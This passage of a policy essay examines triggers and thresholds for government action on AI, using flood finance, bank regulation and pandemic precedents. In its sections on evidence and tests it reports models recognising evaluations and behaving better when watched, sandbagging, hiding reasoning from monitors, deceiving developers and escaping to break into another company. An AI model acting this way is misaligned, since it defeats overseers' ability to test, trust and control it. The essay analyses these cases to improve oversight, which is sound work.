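Some of the best evidence for acting on a forecast comes from northern Bangladesh. In 2020 the United Nations agreed in advance on a trigger, a plan and a source of money for responding to floods on the Jamuna River. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened when the floods came.

The trigger had two stages. On 4 July forecasts gave a better than even chance that the river would stay above its one-in-five-year level for three days, so the World Food Programme began telephoning vulnerable households on existing lists to check their details. On 11 July the second stage, set at 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, released the money. Between 14 and 30 July the programme sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to each of 23,434 households, and most received it before the flood peaked in their area.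 In the severe flood of 2019, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues could not assign the money at random, so they compared about 9,000 households, some of which had received it and some of which had missed out because of how it was paid. To save time, the World Food Programme paid through a single mobile-money company, bKash, and left out households that had no working account with it. The two groups looked much alike apart from a small difference in schooling, but the researchers had no data on income or wealth and could not rule out hidden differences.

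Three months later, about 84 per cent of the children in households that got the money had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80 per cent in the others. Life satisfaction was 19 per cent higher, although still very low. The recipients had also prepared more for the flood. They were 11 per cent more likely to have moved family members to safety and 23 per cent more likely to have moved livestock. In a smaller survey after five months, 29 per cent of households without the money said an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood, and recipients were 62 per cent less likely to say so. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in recipient households were eating better.

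This evidence compares early cash with no cash, so it does not establish that money before a flood does more good than the same money soon afterwards. Pople and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test this. They did examine whether getting the cash each extra day before the flood's peak made a difference. Two of the eight outcomes improved, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. How people used the money is stronger evidence that timing matters, because a family cannot buy food before a flood with cash that arrives three months after it.

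The scheme also had two advantages that an AI plan would lack. Decades of investment had given Bangladesh very accurate river forecasts, so p was high when the trigger fired. And a false alarm would have wasted little, because the money would still have gone to poor families. A government that withdraws an AI model by mistake gives nobody a comparable benefit. The practical lesson that still applies to AI is that the money moved within days because officials had already agreed who would pay, whom they would pay and on what signal.

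### Tripwires for banks

American bank regulators have had fixed triggers since 1991. Before that they had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases in which banks were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if a bank sold everything and repaid its debts. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem.

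Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. Regulators chose which banks to use them on, so differences between the banks may partly explain this result. Still, GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and it recommended a "tripwire system".

Congress passed one the same year, called prompt corrective action. Regulators must put every bank into one of five categories according to its capital and take harsher steps as it falls into lower categories. A bank is undercapitalised if, for instance, its total capital drops below 8 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets. It must then carry out a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, falls to 2 per cent of total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

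The rules had their first hard test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, according to GAO, and 270 of them failed. Only 30 had recovered by the end, and most of the rest were still in trouble. All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, which the law was supposed to prevent. Another 25 banks failed without hitting a tripwire. The median loss to the fund was 27.7 per cent of assets at failed banks that had hit a tripwire and 29.1 per cent at those that had not. When GAO took account of the banks' condition before they failed, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had hit a tripwire, but this difference was not statistically significant.

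A comparison of failed banks cannot show how many banks the rules kept from failing. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the fund, said that banks often hold more capital than required so that they stay clear of the triggers. If so, the rules may have helped most at banks that never failed and so don't appear in these figures. But the rules did not do what Congress wanted once a bank was in trouble.

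GAO's explanation was that capital falls too late, after loans have gone bad and earnings have then dropped. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 per cent at their healthy peers, and most of the failures were still more than a year away. More than 80 per cent of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked were on a regulators' watch list before they failed, typically for about 21 months. Yet in many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank hit a tripwire or failed.

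GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. It recognised that a sensitive trigger catches most of the troubled banks but also leads regulators to intervene in healthy ones. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is the same trade-off between C and L as in the break-even model.

The problem returned in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, costing the fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Regulators had identified many concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024). GAO thought the Federal Reserve may have been slow with Silicon Valley Bank partly because it had no enforceable standards for how banks manage risk, as opposed to how much capital they hold.

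An AI trigger that waits for an attack to cause damage would have the same fault as one based on bank capital. Officials would have to act, but only after most of the chance to prevent harm was gone. Test results and near misses come earlier but are easier to dispute, and officials may well ignore them if they are free to.

### Vaccine contracts and swine flu

In 2009 a trigger worked as planners had intended, but some governments still bought too much vaccine. Countries had built their own plans around the World Health Organization (WHO)'s six-phase alert system for influenza pandemics. On 11 June the WHO declared Phase 6, the highest. Redhead (2009) explained to the US Congress in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* that it did so because the new H1N1 virus had spread geographically, not because the illness had become more severe.

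The planners had in mind a much worse pandemic than swine flu. WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2017) describes how strongly they were influenced by the fear of another pandemic like the one in 1918, which killed an estimated 20 to 50 million people. Swine flu had killed 457 people in Britain by 18 March 2010.

According to *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1*, some vaccine manufacturers had agreements that obliged them to switch to pandemic vaccine, and the declaration, together with a recommendation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, set off a race to produce it. The contracts saved time for the governments that had them but put other countries further back in the queue. Most governments had no such contract and were left without access to the vaccine.

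Britain had planned to buy up to 132 million doses, enough for the whole population, from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline. When the country turned out to need fewer, the government used a break clause to end the Baxter contract. The GlaxoSmithKline contract had no such clause, so taxpayers paid for unneeded doses, as David Williams reported in *Public Finance*.

Hine did not regard the purchase as a mistake. Vaccination is cheap compared with the value of the lives it saves, so buying for a severe pandemic was good value given what the government knew when it made its plans. The break-even model supports this view, since a decision can be sound even if it turns out badly. However, the Health Protection Agency (HPA) wrote that the plans had paid too little attention to adjusting the response to the severity of the threat, and that nobody had developed triggers for starting actions or, "as importantly,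 stopping" them. The review recommended contracts with flexible quantities. It also suggested triggers based more closely on evidence than the WHO and British alert levels were, according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*.

An AI trigger could have the same fault if it measured how widely people use a model, or how well the model scores on a test, instead of how much harm the model could do. The June export controls had the other fault, because they included no terms for ending them.

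### A plan for the wrong disease

The most common objection to planning is that the real emergency will differ from the one planned for, and Britain is the standard example. Influenza remained at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government wrote a new pandemic strategy in 2011. Mengesha and colleagues say the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because the preparations had not anticipated that people without symptoms could pass it on. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) traces how the government abandoned the 2011 strategy. The Inquiry found that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic" by concentrating on influenza and neglecting other pathogens such as coronaviruses, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

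The earlier experience with swine flu makes this more troubling, because a plan can succeed against a mild threat without anyone learning whether it would cope with a severe one. Planners had expected something like the deadly H5N1 bird flu, and the virus turned out to be mild. Hine warned ministers against complacency and proposed changes to the plans, but also called the British response "highly satisfactory".

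The Inquiry thought that better preparation might have reduced both deaths and economic damage in Britain. Parts of the system also coped with the unexpected in 2009. Officials had already used the central government's crisis arrangements, which dated from 2002, in several other emergencies, and Hine found that the arrangements supported decisions well under uncertainty. Arrangements for who meets, who decides and who gives advice depend much less on the type of threat than a stockpile of a particular drug does.

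The best reply to the objection is therefore to prepare actions that would be useful in many scenarios and to review the plan regularly. This only partly answers the objection, because any trigger is narrower than the danger it stands for. A government that had written its AI plan straight after the June episode would probably have concentrated on jailbreaks and foreign users, but the July break-in involved neither.

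### Gaming, permission and lost discretion

A firm that knows the trigger in advance can stay just short of it. Sometimes the government wants this, as when a bank becomes safer by raising more capital to avoid a trigger. But it is a problem if a firm can change the measurement without changing the risk. For example, a developer that runs its own tests could make less effort to draw out a model's best performance, then report a score below the trigger. The model might even lower its own score. Wasil and colleagues imagine a system that can recognise when evaluators are testing it, so that they no longer know whether to trust the results.

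A government can make gaming harder by running its own tests, keeping some of them secret and using several measures at once. The bank data give some support to using several measures. GAO built a statistical model from capital, earnings, bad loans and other indicators, and applied it to data from early 2008. For banks that later failed without touching a tripwire, the model estimated an average chance of failure of about 20 per cent over the next year, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks. GAO could do this because banks all file the same quarterly reports and hundreds of them had failed. AI developers do not yet report in a standard form, and there are very few past disasters to show which indicators matter.

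Published thresholds may also seem to permit everything below them. If a government announces it will intervene when a model reaches a certain level, a developer just under that level can say it has done nothing wrong, and an official can say there is no reason to act yet. The crisis-era regulators who watched banks deteriorate for almost two years fit this description. But regulators were also slow before 1991, when there were no thresholds for intervention, so the thresholds cannot be the whole reason for their reluctance, though they did not end it either. Several thresholds at increasing levels of danger would help, with modest duties such as reporting and extra testing attached to the lowest.

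*If Anyone Builds It* makes a more radical version of this objection. It argues that AI warnings will probably never be clear, because each new sign of trouble is only a little worse than the last, which people have already got used to. It says that laboratory tests in which models lied or tried to escape met with little more than a "collective shrug". On this view, waiting for a trigger becomes an excuse for delay, and frontier development should stop now. Anyone who accepts that AI is already this dangerous has good reason to reject a higher threshold. For those who are unsure, a written threshold can guard against getting used to the warnings, because it stays fixed while people's sense of what is normal shifts. That protection is lost if someone weakens the threshold, as Anthropic weakened its own policy in February.

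The remaining objection is that fixed triggers take away the discretion officials need when the rule does not fit the case. Some critics told GAO that a trigger may even help cause a bank's failure, because investors may refuse to rescue a weak bank if they expect regulators to close it and wipe out their money. But governments have usually left themselves room to act sooner than the trigger requires. According to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that handled emergencies, British planners expected to call the national crisis committee when WHO moved to Phase 4. In 2009 officials met on 26 April, the day before WHO took that step, because they were worried about travellers from Mexico and the United States. Likewise, if American bank regulators find that a bank operates unsafely, they can treat it as if it had less capital than it does, after giving it notice and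 the chance of a hearing.

Letting officials do less than the rule requires is more dangerous, because it reopens the decision to lobbying. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Regulators had used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks because they feared a loss of confidence in the whole banking system. The companies that build the most capable AI models are also few and large. A plan could allow exceptions only if a named official gives written reasons and the exception lapses after a few days. Even then, ministers might be unwilling to shut down a model that banks, hospitals and their own departments depended on.

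## When a finding is credible enough to act on

A trigger is only as reliable as the evidence that a model has reached it. In June 2026, that evidence was a demonstration by Amazon's researchers. Next time it may be a test score, a break-in or an anonymous employee's account, and officials should not trust all of these equally.

### Who brings the warning

| Source | What it can see | Reason to speak | Reason to stay silent |
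|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The model before release, and how customers use it | Avoiding blame later; sometimes publicity | The income from a release |
| **AI security institute** | As much of the model as the developer allows, and sometimes secret intelligence | Finding dangers is its job | It needs developers for access and ministers for money |
| **Outside evaluator** | Usually the same as an institute, or less | Reputation | Fear of losing access or clients |
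| **Rival firm** | The public version, studied by experts | Harm to a competitor | Its own models may have the same flaw |
| **Whistleblower** | Unreleased models and internal arguments | Conscience, or a quarrel with managers | Risk to job, shares and legal position |
| **Incident** | What a model did outside the laboratory | Victims want help | Victims and developers fear embarrassment |

A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been told to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was giving up a product that promised to be much better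 than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A company has little reason to invent faults that would stop it from releasing such a product, so an official could safely accept the finding.

The case is of limited use as a warning for two reasons. OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it is unclear when the company would have told the public. The finding was also about what the model tends to do, so a threshold based only on what a model can do would not cover it. Shelving the model still leaves it inside the company, and OpenAI's research system was also unreleased and inside the company when it attacked Hugging Face in July.

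Amazon's interests in June were mixed, since it had invested heavily in Anthropic and also sold its own AI models. An official could have found a motive for Amazon to exaggerate or to stay silent. In a case like that, an official can learn very little about a finding's credibility from motives, and repeating the demonstration is better.

Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, but officials may find their claims harder to check. In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the Axios reporter Madison Mills. Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and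 that some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These people had reason to keep quiet, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied what these people described. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

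Still, many of the two dozen sources may have heard about the same few tests, so their accounts shouldn't be counted as separate findings. The article doesn't include a test result that an official could compare with a threshold. A government could hardly order a company to delete a model on this evidence, but it could reasonably ask both companies for the records of their containment tests, interview the staff in confidence and send its own evaluators to repeat the tests.

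### Why a test can mislead

Evaluators can miss some of a model's abilities. Drawing out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, takes skilled prompting, suitable tools and patience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier biology benchmarks tested what a model knew from a single query. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions for weeks and consult several models.

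Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured in *EvalDetectBench* how much elicitation matters when testing whether a model can tell a test from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked models which kind each record was. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A fixed set of questions understated a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. Some questions that worked very well on one model produced scores near 0.5 on another, and an evaluator who used only those questions would have concluded that the second model lacked the ability.

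With suitable questions, all 12 models did much better than chance at telling the difference. Scores ran from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family did best, which is a bad sign for tests of the stronger models released since.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that it does. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they added reasoning about being in a test. The model therefore behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested.

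A capability test can understate what a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms, or overstate it if the model recognises a well-known benchmark and looks up the answers. Evaluators cannot easily correct for these errors by first measuring whether the model is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures of this awareness across 37 open models and finds a significant correlation in only 1 of 15 pairs of measures. A developer that reports low awareness on one measure has therefore given little evidence about the others.

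Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to harm. By 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models helped beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

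Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The trial does not establish that the models were harmless. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of that group grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and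 users are both improving. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can exaggerate danger, but much weaker evidence about the danger from any model on sale today.

### One positive result, then another

Suppose that 5 per cent of new models have a dangerous ability. A test catches 90 per cent of them, but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of models without the ability. These numbers are invented, as in the break-even example. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the ability, and 45 of those test positive. Of the 950 without it, 95 also test positive. A model that tests positive therefore has about a 32 per cent chance of having the ability (45 in 140).

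Evaluators now give those 140 models another test, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| Evidence so far | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One positive | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two positives | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| A positive, then a negative | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

Acting is justified when the chance that a model has the dangerous capability exceeds the break-even chance, which is the harm done by acting divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose the break-even chance is 10 per cent for a minor step, such as holding back a release for a week, and 50 per cent for a disruptive one, such as withdrawing a model that hospitals already use. One positive result justifies the delay but not the withdrawal, because about two in three withdrawals made on a single positive would be mistaken.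 Two positives justify both steps. If the repeat test is negative, the chance drops back to 5 per cent, which is too low to justify the delay, so it helps if officials can end the delay quickly.

The starting figure matters a great deal. If only 1 per cent of models have the ability, one positive result means an 8 per cent chance that a model has it, and even two positives mean only 45 per cent. If 20 per cent have it, a single positive already means 69 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, but officials could start from a higher figure for a model that is far more capable than its predecessors or that the developer's own staff have warned about. The November warnings would then make a later positive test more convincing, even if they proved nothing by themselves.

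### Why two tests seldom count as two

Errors in two evaluations of the same model are rarely independent, because evaluators borrow one another's questions and methods and often depend on the developer for the same kind of access.

Suppose that half of the 95 false positives have a cause that both tests share, such as questions with answers on the internet. Those models will all test positive again, as will about 10 per cent of the other half. About 52 harmless models then test positive twice, instead of 9 or 10. The chance that a model with two positives is dangerous falls from 81 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is no longer enough for the costly step.

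Tests that share a flaw can also miss the same dangerous models. In the example, a single test misses 5 of the 50 dangerous models, and two independent tests would both miss a given dangerous model only once in a hundred. But if those five went undetected because they recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, a second test with the same recognisable features would miss all five again. This is plausible because the models Li and colleagues studied recognised many different kinds of evaluation.

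A second test is most useful when it would fail for different reasons than the first. If the first test was a set of written questions, evaluators could then watch people use the model on a practical task, or a team with no ties to the developer could design its own test. Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and in some experiments they have changed a model's behaviour by suppressing those signs. But the best checks may be too slow. An official with two days to decide cannot wait for an eight-week laboratory trial, so evaluators would need to have a faster second test ready beforehand.

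### Acting when nobody can rule a danger out

Developers have sometimes acted on much weaker evidence than two positive tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

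The laboratory trial helps to check these decisions because Claude Opus 4 was among the models that participants could use. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after Anthropic released it, and the results still did not prove danger. They did not rule it out either, because the data were compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chance of success. A government that required proof of danger would therefore have reached the opposite decision from a developer that had to rule danger out.

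The best argument for the precautionary standard is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever has the best access to the model. A developer that must show its model is not dangerous has a reason to test thoroughly, whereas it gains by running few tests and sharing little if a government must prove the danger. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed the same logic, since the model had to meet a bar and nobody had to prove that it would hurt anyone. But a developer could still run weak tests, so someone else would have to check how well the tests elicited the model's capabilities.

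The phrase "could not rule out" has no obvious limit. No test can exclude an ability completely, and developers will be able to exclude fewer and fewer abilities as models improve. In the invented example, a single negative result leaves a 0.6 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A government that wanted to use the phrase would have to choose how low that chance must be for the ability to count as ruled out.

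The evidence required should also depend on who bears the burden of the response. Anthropic and OpenAI applied the "could not rule out" standard to their own products and kept the models on sale with extra safeguards. A state that withdrew a model on the same grounds would impose a far larger burden, much of it on customers who had done nothing wrong. The standard is therefore reasonable for requiring safeguards, further testing or a short delay. Officials should need positive evidence from tests with different weaknesses before withdrawing a model, but not certainty, which would usually come only after an attack.

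### Who may see the evidence

Outsiders can check a finding only if they can see it, and in the United States they have seen less since June. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gil's summary in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) gives a similar account but appears to draw on the same newspaper report, so it adds little confirmation.

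The Associated Press provided better confirmation in November, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. This establishes that publication stopped, but the claim about who ordered it still rests on the Journal's sources.

In the dispute over Fable 5, the export control bureau and Anthropic both cited CAISI, but the public had no CAISI report to help it judge between them.

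There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. A full account of a jailbreak would show attackers how to repeat it, and developers can train a model on test questions once they are public. Neither reason applies to the rules for testing. Yet the White House has not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. A secret framework cannot give developers predictability, which is one of the main reasons to decide in advance.

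Secrecy also makes political pressure harder to detect. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that somebody could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. It has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

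Governments could protect the dangerous details and still publish the conclusion. The developer needs the full demonstration to repair the model, and a second institute needs it to repeat the test. Legislators and the public mostly need to know what the evaluators concluded, how many separate tests support that conclusion and whether any evaluators disagreed.

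## How a threshold is written

Once officials accept a finding, they have to compare it with a threshold, and the result can depend on a few words in that threshold. OpenAI's models broke into another company in July, yet the state laws on AI incidents may not have required OpenAI to report it, largely because nobody was physically injured. A law requiring developers to report any unauthorised intrusion by a model would have covered the break-in.

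### What a threshold can measure

The earliest available measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. California's figure does not include that extra power, so a model could become much more capable without getting closer to the threshold. Compute is better suited to deciding which companies a law covers, which is how California uses it.

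A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which evaluators can test before release and so before anyone comes to harm. The threshold fails if evaluators don't draw out the model's best performance, if the model detects that it is being tested, or if the wording is so loose that two evaluators can disagree about whether the same results meet it.

A threshold of estimated risk also accounts for safeguards and for who is likely to misuse the model. This is closer to what a government cares about, since a dangerous model that only ten vetted researchers can use may threaten the public less than a weaker one that anybody can download. OpenAI's framework used this kind of threshold in 2024, when it rated a model's danger with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a later version that uses two levels of capability instead, "High" and "Critical".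 Officials could apply a risk threshold as soon as somebody was willing to make an estimate. But nobody can observe risk directly, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can often find defensible assumptions that produce a low enough estimate.

Some thresholds depend on what a model actually does, such as deceiving its developer or copying itself to another computer. A model may cross one of these well before it does serious harm, but the threshold is useful only if somebody notices. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission, yet in July the company still took at least nine days to discover that its models had escaped.

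Harm that has already happened, such as deaths or financial losses, is the easiest to prove, but it appears last. By then a government can only limit the damage and try to prevent it from happening again. It may never learn of some harms. For instance, if thieves copy a model's weights, the developer cannot see how the thieves use them.

### Report early, act later

A government can attach different duties to different capability levels. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a US government project to build AI that matches humans in every field. She recommends that its staff report capabilities at a lower level than would justify a pause, with "a significant buffer" between the two.

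The same reasoning applies to private developers, because reporting is much less of a burden than acting. A report takes some staff time, and California exempts it from public records requests. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under the break-even rule, a less burdensome step is worth taking on weaker evidence.

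A margin also gives officials time to prepare. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on an exercise in breaking into practice systems. By November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. Suppose that a government planned to act at 80 per cent. The level for reporting would have to allow for how fast scores rise each month (g), the longest gap between tests (d), the time needed to prepare a response (r) and how far a test might understate a model's ability (u):

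margin = g × (d + r) + u

Scores in this example rose by about 16 points a month; the other numbers here are invented. If developers test monthly, officials need a month to prepare and a test score might be 10 points too low, the margin is 16 × 2 + 10 = 42 points, so developers should report at 38 per cent.

Even a margin that wide might not have been enough. GPT-5 would have fallen below the reporting level, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been only 4 points short of the level for action. If OpenAI had tested nothing in between, officials would have received their first report with almost no time left. OpenAI responded to the jump in scores by planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Progress comes in jumps, so it makes sense to add triggers that do not depend on a score. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants reports at regular intervals and whenever developers increase effective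 compute (a measure that accounts for better algorithms) by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

### Three laws and one company policy

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report a "serious incident". *Article 73* sets this duty for AI in high-risk uses. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, lists four outcomes, three of which depend on the word "serious". The European Commission has drafted guidance on what the terms mean, but it applies only to high-risk systems,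 according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

California and New York both use the term "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act in 2026, adopting California's definitions almost word for word. The main difference is the deadline in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | What developers must report | Deadline |
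|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | An incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| **California, SB 53** | Theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
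| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same four categories | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The figures were a political choice. The threshold in an earlier draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion.

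The figures do not apply to every incident, since one injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model. But if a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, neither state would require a report under these categories until somebody was hurt. A jailbreak like the one Amazon found in June would not qualify either. According to SB 53's statement of purpose, reporting should help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, yet the emergence of a capability is not one of the four categories.

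Both states partly fill the gap by requiring regular reports. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule, though in New York the state has to agree to it. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a fine if they don't.

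New York's deadline is better than California's because a developer cannot gain time by being slow to decide what happened. According to City & State New York (2025), legislators won this wording from the governor, who had proposed California's 15 days. The state will get reports faster as a result, but it gave up some earlier warnings. The 2025 version of the law would also have covered an incident that only showed an increased risk of harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

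Company thresholds can cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic uses footnotes to explain the vague terms in its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists whom a model could replace might be hundreds. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. Without that baseline, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to the one before.

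Until May 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording is clearer, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### A stress test on ten incidents

Drafters can find out whether a rule works by trying it on real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did this with their own rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as finance and public health, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor goes through them in order:

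1. **Causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leak out, or did the developer lose control? If so, the assessor escalates without waiting for harm, much as countries must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox.
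4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
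8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries?

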